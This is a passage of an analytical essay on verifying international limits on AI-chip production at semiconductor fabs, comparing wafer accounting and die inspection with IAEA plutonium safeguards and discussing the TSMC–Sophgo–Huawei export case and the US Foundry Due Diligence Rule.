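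AMD's MI300X poses a different problem because it is a large accelerator, with eight stacks of HBM, built from several small dies. Eight computing dies of about 115 mm² each sit on top of four larger base dies. A wafer holds more than 500 of the computing dies, so by die size it would look like a wafer of phone processors. It would also have no HBM contacts, because those are on the base dies, which are made on an older node. An inspector who relied on die size and HBM contacts would therefore approve the wafers of computing dies and suspect only the wafers of base dies. The internal layout would still help, because the computing dies consist almost entirely of matrix and vector units, which a phone processor would not.

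Phone processors also contain components for multiplying matrices, which they use for photographs and speech, so a rule against chips with such components would cover nearly every new smartphone. Apple says the AI block in its A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, performs 35 trillion operations a second. The H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers, more than fifty times as many. The parties would need a threshold, perhaps for the area of the die that matrix components may occupy, and laptop and desktop processors would fall at many points between the phone chip and the H100.

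All these companies chose their designs for commercial reasons. A state that expected inspections could go further and split an accelerator into phone-sized dies, use ordinary memory, or surround the matrix units with blocks it never intended to use. These changes would reduce performance, possibly by a lot. A state that wants plutonium, by contrast, can't redesign the isotope to stop it emitting neutrons. It can put lead or a neutron absorber around the plutonium, but inspectors know to look for those.

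### Comparing a chip with its design

An inspector could check whether a wafer holds the product that the fab declared, instead of whether it holds AI chips. With a trusted copy of the design, the inspector could do this by comparing images. Chip-security researchers have been working on this kind of comparison for years to detect hardware Trojans, which are secret changes that a factory or someone else in the supply chain might make to a chip.

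The most relevant experiment is by Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used four real chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. The red team made 40 small changes to the design files so that the files no longer matched the chips. The blue team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and searched for differences. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were at 28 nm. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells (the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip), or roughly one for every 3,000 cells.

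The 28 nm node is about six generations older than N3, and later work has not closed the gap. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that academic research is falling further behind modern process nodes. The usual method destroys the chip. A technician dissolves or mills away the package, often cuts one sample in half to see how thick the layers are, and then removes the layers one at a time. An electron microscope photographs each layer in small tiles, which software joins and searches for wires and transistors. Preparation and imaging equipment can cost millions of dollars. The published results are also hard to build on. The reviewers tried all 30 sets of tools or data that researchers had released and could reproduce the key results of only seven.

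The difficulty comes partly from the density of modern chips. *SAMSEM* (2026), which presents a method for tracing metal wires in such images, points out that noise or distortion can make two neighbouring wires look connected when they aren't. Someone reconstructing the whole circuit can tolerate very few of these mistakes, because each one may connect the wrong transistors. The images also vary a great deal with the microscope and its settings.

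Reassignment is much easier to detect than a Trojan. The red team changed 40 details, whereas a fab that prints accelerators in place of phone processors changes practically every cell on the wafer. The inspector doesn't need a complete circuit and can accept a fairly high error rate. If the false-alarm rate from the 2023 experiment held at newer nodes, a chip that matched its design would appear to differ from it in about 0.03% of its cells, and a completely different product would differ nearly everywhere. An inspector could set the limit at 1% and rarely be wrong. Nobody has published such error rates for N5 or N3, but even if the rate were a hundred times higher, the inspector could raise the limit and still tell the two products apart. The inspector would probably need to check only a few small areas per die and destroy only a handful of dies from the thousands of wafers that a fab starts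 each month.

Subtler cheating would be harder to catch. If a state enlarged the AI block of a legitimate phone processor, most of the die would still match, and the inspector would need to examine more of it to find the part that didn't.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays can show a chip's layers without anyone having to remove them one by one. The most precise method, ptychography, moves the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny overlapping steps and records how the beam scatters at each one. A computer then reconstructs the image. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how researchers at the Swiss laboratory imaged a commercial chip made at the 7 nm node with a resolution of 4 nm, which is fine enough to show individual transistors.

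The sample, however, was less than 5 micrometres across, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the synchrotron, the large accelerator that produces the X-rays, could in theory reduce this to an hour. Even at that speed, an 800 mm² die has the area of about 40 million such samples, and imaging them one after another would take more than 4,000 years.

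Larger samples can be imaged at lower resolution. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* describes imaging a piece of a 16 nm chip measuring about 25 by 93 by 4 micrometres. The scan took 12.5 hours at an American synchrotron. The first step of the conventional reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight graphics processors, so the researchers were looking for a faster method. The Paul Scherrer Institute has also imaged a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution with laminography, a related technique that works on flat samples and doesn't require cutting out an isolated piece.

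Inspectors can't take a synchrotron to a fab, so a laboratory instrument would be more practical. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology from a modified electron microscope. Its beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, producing X-rays that pass through the circuit to a detector. The team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for their previous detector, and calculated that less than two hours would have given similar quality. The resolution was 75–80 nm, which was enough for the 160 nm wires in their sample. However, the chip came from the 130 nm node, which was new around 2001, and the team had to grind the sample down to six layers of circuit and a little silicon. They write that chipmakers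 have no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging in their own plants at resolutions below 500 nm.

These techniques were not designed for arms control, and an inspector could manage with far less detail than they provide. Blocks of memory and computing units are often tens or hundreds of micrometres wide, so ordinary optical microscopes can distinguish many products while the early layers are exposed. X-ray imaging would be worthwhile mainly for a small area of a suspicious finished die. For routine checks, an inspector could more simply photograph a random selection of wafers in the first weeks of production, at a resolution that shows the blocks but not the transistors.

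### Who would object to the pictures

A good enough image of a chip can also help someone copy it. Karadağ and colleagues note that the techniques they review can extract design secrets as well as find Trojans. The secrets on a wafer belong to at least two companies. The layout belongs to the customer, such as Apple or Nvidia. The materials and layer thicknesses reveal part of the fab's manufacturing process, which a manufacturer such as TSMC would be at least as anxious to protect, especially if some inspectors came from a country with competing fabs.

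Secrecy already hampers the people who develop inspection tools. Software that learns to recognise the parts of a chip needs many example images, and the companies with the best ones have good reasons not to share them. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) proposes using artificial images to make up for the shortage of real ones.

The information in a wafer is less sensitive once its chips are on sale. Anyone can buy a phone or graphics card and open it up, and commercial analysts routinely publish die sizes and photographs of the main blocks. An inspector who learns that a wafer holds last year's phone processor has learned little that a rival couldn't find out. Unreleased chips and the details of the newest processes are much more sensitive, and a leading fab has both on its production lines.

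Nuclear negotiators have faced a harder version of this problem. An inspector who measures the radiation from a warhead could learn about its design, and no country will allow that. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on what became known as an information barrier. The detector sits inside a shielded enclosure with a simple computer, which analyses the measurement and switches on a green or red light, and the inspector sees only the light. In their version, the computer checked agreed attributes: whether plutonium was present, whether its isotopes were in the proportions typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeded a set threshold. Another approach compares the item with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine.

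Both approaches could in principle work for wafers. An attribute barrier would contain a microscope and software that measured die size, looked for HBM contacts and estimated the area of the matrix units. It would show a green light if all of these were below the agreed limits. The light would reveal very little about the chip, although an unusual design like the MI300X might defeat the test. A template barrier would hold an image of the declared product and report only whether the wafer matched it.

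Templates might be easier to arrange for chips than for warheads. The inspector has to be convinced that the warhead used to make the template is genuine, and the host can't simply open it up to prove this. For a phone processor already on the market, the inspector could buy a few phones in ordinary shops in different countries and make the template from their processors. The first batches of a new processor go through the fab months before the phone is on sale, so the designer would have to supply the reference, and someone would need to check that it was really a phone processor.

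The fab's operator would also worry that the enclosure secretly stored images, and the inspector would worry that the operator had rigged it to show green. Arms control researchers have suggested building several identical copies and letting the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. The IAEA has dealt with a milder form of this problem, because it shares some instruments with plant operators under written procedures that protect the independence of its conclusions. But no warhead treaty has yet made routine use of an information barrier, and there seems to be no published prototype for wafers.

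Baker expected secrecy concerns about AI chips to be manageable with methods that protect privacy, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and states have accepted inspectors and equipment close to sensitive information. That argument was mainly about the data and software of people who use AI chips. At a fab, the inspector needs to examine the secret itself. Still, a green light that depends on die size and a few large features would reveal much less than a warhead measurement without a barrier.

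An attribute check for wafers would need more updating than its nuclear counterpart. Plutonium's isotopes will be the same in thirty years, so an attribute that identifies weapons material today will still identify it then. But Nvidia and AMD now aim to release new accelerators about once a year, and each generation could require the parties to agree on new limits.

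## Counting error and the quantity that matters

An inspector who finds a gap in the accounts and knows what kind of item is missing still has to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter. For plutonium, states have agreed on a threshold of 8 kg, but measurements at a large plant are far too imprecise to reveal a loss of that size. Inspectors can count wafers exactly, but nobody has settled how many missing wafers would be serious.

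### A year's plutonium at a large plant

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year. About 1% of used fuel is plutonium, so at that capacity the plant would handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities.

How large the plant's MUF could be through measurement error alone follows from the IAEA's expected error for plutonium reprocessing. This is a standard deviation of 0.010, or 1%, of the material handled, so over a year

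$$\sigma_{MUF} = 0.010 \times 8{,}000\ \text{kg} = 80\ \text{kg}$$

If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, MUF will fall between −80 and +80 kg in about two years out of three. The standard deviation of 80 kg equals ten significant quantities.

The inspector then needs an alarm limit. Suppose the agency will accept a false alarm in 5% of balances. On a normal curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the limit is 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. If the operator removes an amount *M*, the whole curve moves up by *M*. For 95% of results to exceed the limit, the new centre has to be another 1.645σ above it:

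$$M = 1.645\,\sigma + 1.645\,\sigma = 3.29\,\sigma \approx 263\ \text{kg}$$

The smallest loss that the balance would detect with 95% probability is therefore about 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. Even a theft of 80 kg would set off the alarm only about a quarter of the time. The agency now gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, and at that rate the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg.

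Small plants can detect much smaller losses because the error grows with the amount handled. The invented fuel plant took in 400 kg of plutonium a year. The expected error for such plants is 0.5%, which gives a standard deviation of 2 kg and a detectable loss of 6.6 kg, less than the significant quantity of 8 kg. The table shows how much plutonium a site can handle in one balance period before its detectable loss reaches 8 kg.

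| Type of site | Expected error | Plutonium handled when the detectable loss reaches 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 243 kg |
| Scrap storage | 4% | 61 kg |
| Waste storage | 25% | 10 kg |

### The argument over large plants

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990, while the plant was being planned. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports Miller's result as 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium rather than 8. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

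The agency had known about the problem. According to Lyman, it had adopted a looser standard for such plants, based on what the available instruments could detect, which it calculated using the same factor of 3.29. By 1991, the standard had disappeared from the agency's inspection criteria. Some observers took its removal as a sign of stricter accounting, but Lyman suspected that removing it mainly hid an embarrassing number.

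Lyman also pointed out that the expected error for reprocessing was still 1% in 2001, and the 2022 edition of the agency's glossary has the same figure. This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because the agency set these values in the 1970s as errors that plants could achieve in normal operation, and a well-run modern plant may do better. The agency regularly updates a separate list of target errors for individual measurements. But even if a plant halved its overall error to 0.5%, its detectable loss would be 132 kg a year. Reducing that to 8 kg would require an error of about 0.03%.

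Miller suggested closing the balance more often. If the error stays at 1% of the material processed since the last balance, a shorter period reduces the error in kilograms.

| Balance period | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

With weekly balances, inspectors could detect the sudden removal of a single significant quantity. They would also find out much sooner, which matters because the agency's basic goal for separated plutonium is to detect a diversion within a month. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so a plant that did one every week would never operate. The practical alternative is near-real-time accountancy, but its estimates of the plutonium still inside the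 machinery have their own errors, which the table leaves out.

Frequent balances are also less effective against slow theft. Someone who took about 150 grams a week would have 8 kg after a year, but each week's theft would be only a tenth of that week's standard deviation. The inspector could add up the weekly results, but how much this helps depends on the type of error. Random errors partly cancel, so if all the errors were random, the standard deviation for the year would fall to 11 kg and the detectable loss to about 36 kg. A systematic error, such as a scale that always reads slightly low, adds up week after week. If all the errors were systematic, the detectable loss would again be 263 kg. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 52 tests a year would also produce two or three false alarms if nothing were stolen.

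Near real time accountancy has had mixed results. In 2001, the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, described its system there as fully operational. A pipe at Thorp later leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, and about 190 kg of plutonium escaped in solution. The plant's accountants did find the first sign of trouble, in March 2005, before any safety alarm sounded. In *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, Frey, Bakel and colleagues found that at plants the size of Rokkasho the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg remained low even with the most optimistic methods in use. They thought it was particularly low at the front end of the plant, where the amount of plutonium arriving is estimated from the fuel's history in the reactor.

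A discrepancy can also take years to explain. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, the amount of material unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator thought it was stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handle plutonium and measured it there with an instrument, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg. The IAEA therefore couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity and wanted the boxes cut open. The operator resisted until the dispute became public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the figure to less than 10 kg.

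NPPP (2016), a project on nuclear proliferation at the University of Texas, blames the lack of progress on industry opposition to intrusive inspections, national concerns about sovereignty, and cost. Defenders of the system reply that inspectors use cameras and seals as well as the balance. A thief has to get past those too, so the 263 kg reflects the weakness of the balance and not of the whole inspection. But cameras and seals help less if the thief is the operator, who knows the building best.

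### Whether 8 kg is too much

In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) argued that the agreed threshold, the significant quantity, should be cut from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and from 25 kg to 3 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Cochran and Paine calculated that the same design with 3 kg would explode with the force of about 1,000 tonnes, and that a skilled designer could get the same result from 1 kg by compressing the metal more. They said the United States had tested devices with 1 to 2 kg in 1951. American regulators already applied their strictest rules to anyone holding 2 kg. Cochran and Paine also objected to the allowance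 for manufacturing losses, because a state could recover much of that material. They noted that a state could also take less than a bomb's worth from each of several plants.

In newspaper reports that Cochran and Paine reprinted, David Kyd, a spokesman for the IAEA, admitted that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. He said that member states set the benchmarks, and that stricter ones could easily double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested a figure of 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led nuclear weapon design at Los Alamos, opposed the change. He accepted that experts could make a bomb with less material but doubted that terrorists could. An executive at a nuclear fuel company accused the campaigners of trying to shut down reprocessing.

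The agency formally replied that repeated reviews, which considered bomb design and inspection costs, had not justified a change. It added that assurance was "a continuum", since inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount. This is true, but the chance can be very small. At the large reprocessing plant, an alarm is hardly more likely after the theft of 8 kg than after no theft.

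Cochran and Paine have the better technical case, and Kyd largely conceded it. The significant quantity has stayed at 8 kg partly because a lower figure would be expensive and hard to enforce. At 1 kg, one standard deviation at the large reprocessing plant would be 80 significant quantities instead of ten. Still, everyone was arguing about a range from 1 to 8 kg, and a bomb does need some minimum amount of plutonium. An inspection system can work with a somewhat wrong threshold if the parties accept it and it stays the same.

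### From accelerators to wafers

A wafer account has almost none of this measurement trouble. If two inspectors disagree about whether a pod contains 24 or 25 wafers, they can count again. An honest fab may still report a gap because somebody failed to record a broken wafer, but it can correct that mistake, whereas nobody can eliminate the 80 kg by measurement.

The difficulty is to say how large a gap would matter. Governments care about accelerators, so the inspector has to convert accelerators into wafers. For the H100's 814 mm² die, the formula for dies per wafer gives

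$$N \approx \frac{70{,}686}{814} - \frac{942}{40.3} \approx 87 - 23 \approx 63$$

Dies this large lose a greater share of the wafer at the edge than phone processors do, and a stray particle is also more likely to spoil them. If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the share of dies with no defect is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where *A* is the area of the die. An H100-sized die with a yield of 60% implies about 0.063 defects per square centimetre, and at that density 94% of phone processors measuring 100 mm² would work.

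At the assumed yield of 60%, an accelerator wafer gives about 38 working chips. An agreement might treat 100,000 accelerators, about as many as the largest training clusters had in 2024, as the amount that matters. Making them would take about 2,600 wafers.

Other proposals use much smaller numbers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement that would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the computing power of one H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and come from less than half a wafer.

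Both amounts are tiny compared with the output of a large fab. Cutress (2020), in *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*, reported that TSMC said its Fab 18 could produce more than a million 5 nm wafers a year.

| Amount | Wafers at 60% yield | Share of a million wafers a year | Production time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators | about 2,600 | 0.26% | just under a day |
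| 16 accelerators | 0.42 | 0.00004% | about 13 seconds |

Eight kilograms of plutonium is 0.1% of what the large reprocessing plant handles in a year. The larger chip threshold is a similar share of production, but unlike the nuclear inspector, someone counting wafers could detect a loss of that size. Counting wafers could not enforce the smaller threshold, because a single missing wafer could supply two illegal clusters. Scher and colleagues, whose limit applies to chips kept in one place, would enforce it by tracking the chips themselves.

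The number of working accelerators is less certain than the number of wafers because it also depends on yield. At a yield of 40%, 2,600 wafers would provide about 66,000 working accelerators, and at 80% they would provide 131,000. Fabs treat yield as a commercial secret, and it depends partly on what the customer is willing to sell. Nvidia designed the H100 with 144 computing blocks and sells it with 132 switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still pass. Inspectors could watch the tests that identify working dies, or they could set the limit as if every die worked, which would make 100,000 accelerators equivalent to about 1,600 wafers.

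### Why there is no 8 kg of computing power

An agreement could also define its threshold as the IAEA does, as the approximate amount from which a forbidden result cannot be excluded. That result could be the one banned in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of AI training). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many.

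Suppose an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, half its peak with 8-bit numbers. Then 32 accelerators, fewer than one wafer provides, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a year. About 380 could complete it in a month, and about 12,000 in a day. The 16 accelerators that the draft allows would take two years.

A state with half the plutonium needed for a bomb can't make the bomb by waiting twice as long, but a developer with half the accelerators can often complete the same training run in twice the time, as long as the model fits in memory. Kahn and Horowitz write in their AI Frontiers commentary that AI's strategic value is continuous. The parties could still agree on a number, but they would first have to decide how long a violation may go undetected.

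The lack of a threshold has a practical cost, because inspectors use one to plan their work. The IAEA calculates how many items to check with the formula

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of items a thief must tamper with to obtain the amount that matters. The invented fab has about 60,000 wafers in process, in 2,400 pods. If 2,600 missing wafers matter, a thief must empty at least 104 pods, and an inspector must open 69 to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. If a single missing wafer matters, the thief needs to tamper with only one pod, and the inspector must open 2,280 for the same chance of finding it.

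For a given threshold, the check is more reliable for wafers than for nuclear material. A thief can take a little plutonium from each of many containers, keeping every loss within the measurement error. Taking one wafer from each pod would make the theft easier to find, because every pod would be visibly short. The thief could fill the gaps with dummy wafers, but the inspector could check whether the wafers have patterned dies.

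### How a wafer threshold would drift

Even if the parties agreed on a number of wafers, it would soon be out of date, because chips improve and the same number of wafers provides more computing power each year. The increase per wafer is smaller than the advertised performance of each new chip suggests. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, but it contains two dies, each roughly the size of the H100's single die. A wafer of B200 dies therefore provides only about 14% more 8-bit computing power. The gain is larger if developers switch to the 4-bit numbers that the B200 also supports.

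Algorithms improve too, so developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement takes effect than models trained at that scale today. The rate of improvement is hard to measure, and estimates vary widely. If *g* is the yearly gain in computing power per wafer and *h* the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, each as a multiple, the number of wafers that provides a fixed capability after *t* years is

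$$W_t = \frac{W_0}{(g\,h)^t}$$

The table starts from 2,600 wafers and assumes that computing power per wafer grows by 25% a year.

| Assumed gain in algorithmic efficiency | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,080 wafers | 1,330 wafers | 850 wafers |
| Twofold each year | 1,040 wafers | 170 wafers | 27 wafers |
| Fourfold each year | 520 wafers | 21 wafers | less than one wafer |

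The three rates are only examples, but they show that the result depends mostly on software. In the middle case, a limit equal to almost a day of Fab 18's output shrinks in five years to little more than one pod. Inspectors at the fab could not find out which rate applied.

Ageing works in the opposite direction. Accelerators run hot, and some fail. If 5% failed each year, about 60% of a hidden stock would still work after ten years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a hidden stock loses only about 0.03% in a decade. (Plutonium-241, a minor component, has a half-life of only 14 years, and accountants have to correct for its decay.) An unexplained gap in a plutonium account from the 1970s could therefore still represent enough material for a bomb. A gap in a wafer account from ten years ago would matter less, although better algorithms would make the surviving chips more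 useful than they were when new.

To deal with drift, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would restrict research into better algorithms and let the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect. The research restrictions would slow the drift if governments could enforce them. The council in charge would at first have only two members, the United States and China, partly so that it could act quickly. The two countries would still have to agree on how fast AI was improving before each change, and the one with more to gain from the old limit would have a reason to delay.

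## The argument that wafer counts verify little without design, process and customer information

Even if the parties revised a wafer threshold every year, an inspector could confirm that a fab had kept to it without knowing whether the fab had kept to the agreement. The invented fab that starts 60,000 wafers a quarter could account for every one of them and still have printed the wrong chips, or sold permitted chips to a forbidden buyer. The argument against relying on wafer counts goes like this:

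1. A violation consists in what a fab makes and for whom.
2. A fab can change its products and its customers without changing its wafer count.
3. The count is therefore equally likely whether the fab complies or cheats, so it is no evidence of either.

### What a balanced account is worth as evidence

An observation is evidence of cheating if it is more likely when a fab cheats than when it complies. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

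$$LR = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{violation})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{compliance})}$$

To update a suspicion, the inspector multiplies the odds of cheating by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a fab is cheating, or odds of 1 to 9. An honest fab's wafer account closes at zero 98% of the time, and an unresolved clerical mistake keeps it open the other 2%. A fab that smuggles out finished wafers would close its account only 5% of the time. If the inspector suspects smuggling and the account closes, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, and the suspicion should fall from 10% to about 0.6%. But a fab that prints accelerators on wafers declared as phone processors closes its account 98% of the time, just like an honest one, so if the inspector suspects this instead, the ratio is 1 and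 the suspicion stays at 10%.

In practice the inspector doesn't know how a fab would cheat. If nine cheats in ten would choose reassignment, a closed account has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 and lowers a 10% suspicion of cheating to about 9%. A wafer count is therefore weak evidence of compliance overall and no evidence about reassignment. Cheats also have more reason to reassign wafers as inspectors get better at catching missing ones.

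The ratio for reassignment may not be exactly 1 either. The number of wafers in process equals the rate of starts multiplied by the processing time (Little's law). If the accelerators need more layers of wiring and take 3.3 months instead of 3, using a tenth of the starts for them would raise the stock in process by 1%, from 60,000 wafers to 60,600, though the account would still balance. To use this difference, an inspector would need a reliable processing time for each product, and a few machine breakdowns could easily change the stock by more.

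### Which rules depend on the product

Under most rules that governments might adopt, though not all, a violation would depend on what a fab makes and for whom.

| Rule | Information an inspector needs | Use of the wafer count |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on advanced wafer starts | Wafer account, process node of each production line | Tests compliance directly |
| Cap on the number of AI chips | Wafer starts for each product, dies per wafer, yield, packaging records | Gives an upper limit only |
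| Ban on AI chips | Design or image of every product, contents of finished packages | None while the fab makes anything else |
| Required on-chip features | Design, samples of finished chips, the software and keys loaded onto them | None |
| Barred customers | Orders, owners of each customer, deliveries after packaging | None |

All five rules also depend on some assurance that there are no undeclared fabs.

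The argument fails for a cap on wafer starts, because that rule directly limits the number of wafers. Its starting point is sound for the other four rules.

Verifying the rule on features takes the most information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one feature governments might require, which lets a chip prove its location remotely. Servers around the world send the chip messages and time its replies, and the chip identifies itself with a secret key. A wafer count is the same whether or not the chips have the circuit for this, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. So an inspector would have to check that the design includes the circuit, that the fab printed it, and that whoever loaded the key kept it secret.

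### What a change of product involves

A fab needs a new set of masks to print a new chip. At the most advanced nodes, the mask set alone costs more than ten million dollars and takes at least weeks to make. TSMC makes most of its own advanced masks, so a new set need not appear in any outside company's order book. Inspectors could still count the blank plates that masks are made from. Nearly all the blanks for EUV masks come from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, and a fab that received 200 should be able to show what it had drawn on each. A register of masks would be much shorter than a register of wafers and far more useful for detecting reassignment.

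Once the masks are in the fab, the lithography machines log which one they load for each batch. The fab's software also assigns every batch a product code and a route, which is the list of steps its wafers go through. Two products on the same node share most of their route but may differ in the number of wiring layers or types of transistor. An operator could falsify the codes but would have to keep them consistent with the records of hundreds of machines.

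Testing also leaves physical traces. The test probes sit on a card whose pins match the chip's contacts, so a new design needs a new card and a new test program. At the packaging plant, an accelerator typically needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a large base, and a silicon interposer, which connects the memory to the processor. Phone processors use none of these in the same form. Unlike masks, the memory usually comes from another company, often in another country.

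Whistleblower programmes and interviews are another source of information, and the *Mechanisms* report considers them likely to be effective for checking claims, including those about chip production. Switching products would involve mask makers, test engineers and packaging staff, who would all have to know about the switch or believe a cover story.

A fab can change its product without changing its wafer count, but other records would change. Suppose inspectors also check the mask register, and the check clears an honest fab 95% of the time and a fab that has reassigned wafers to another product 20% of the time. If the inspectors had put the chance of reassignment at 10%, a clean result would lower it to about 2%.

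Undeclared production leaves the faintest traces at a fab that already makes accelerators legally. The fab has the masks, the probe cards and an arrangement with a packaging plant, so it needs nothing new to make more accelerators than it declared. Inspectors would have to find out how often the lithography machines loaded each mask, or count the accelerators after packaging.

### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

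TSMC has made a very large number of AI dies that ended up with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, even though US trade restrictions have barred TSMC from producing chips for Huawei since September 2020. In the autumn of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, which uses the Ascend 910B processor. The teardown showed that part of the processor came from Taiwan, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

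The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency mining equipment maker Bitmain. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that Sophgo's chip matched the one in the Ascend 910B. TechSpot, citing Reuters' sources, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them on to TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei. TSMC said it had delivered nothing to Huawei since September 2020, which could be literally true if it delivered only to Sophgo.

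The number of dies is uncertain. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip* reports that Reuters put the number at nearly three million. Neither figure comes from TSMC's own records. At 50 to 100 working dies per wafer, the order would have taken between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers.

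TSMC had no inspectors counting its wafers, but if it had, they would have had no reason to object. TSMC started these wafers, finished them and shipped them to the customer that had ordered them, so every wafer could have been accounted for.

An image of the die wouldn't necessarily have raised suspicion either, because it would have shown an AI accelerator and Sophgo openly specialised in AI chips. A comparison with older designs would have been more useful. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910, which the new chip closely resembled, so it may have had the evidence it needed in its own archive. The order book correctly named Sophgo as the customer, but no fab record contained the important fact, which was Sophgo's connection to Huawei.

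The wafer counts would have been more informative if they had been listed by customer. Tens of thousands of advanced wafers is a lot for a designer of Sophgo's size, and an inspector who saw that many under Sophgo's name could have asked which products they were for.

The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. In April 2025, Reuters' sources said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case, since the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) added that it was unclear how and when the case would end, and no settlement seems to have become public since. Huawei has meanwhile kept its dies. A year after the original discovery, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used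 TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

The fab in this case seems to have been deceived. Under an agreement between rival states, however, a government might order its own fab to take part in the deception, and the fab's staff would then help hide the connection.

### The US Foundry Due Diligence Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, responded to cases like this in January 2025. It issued what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, officially titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry is a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs. US export controls also apply to fabs abroad that use American technology, including TSMC's.

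Under the older guidance, a foundry had to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The foundry also could not always check what it was making. Some contracts forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file.

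The rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a processor or other logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, the bureau presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The exporter can overcome this presumption in three ways:

- The designer is one that the bureau has approved or that counts as authorised.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it is below the transistor limit.
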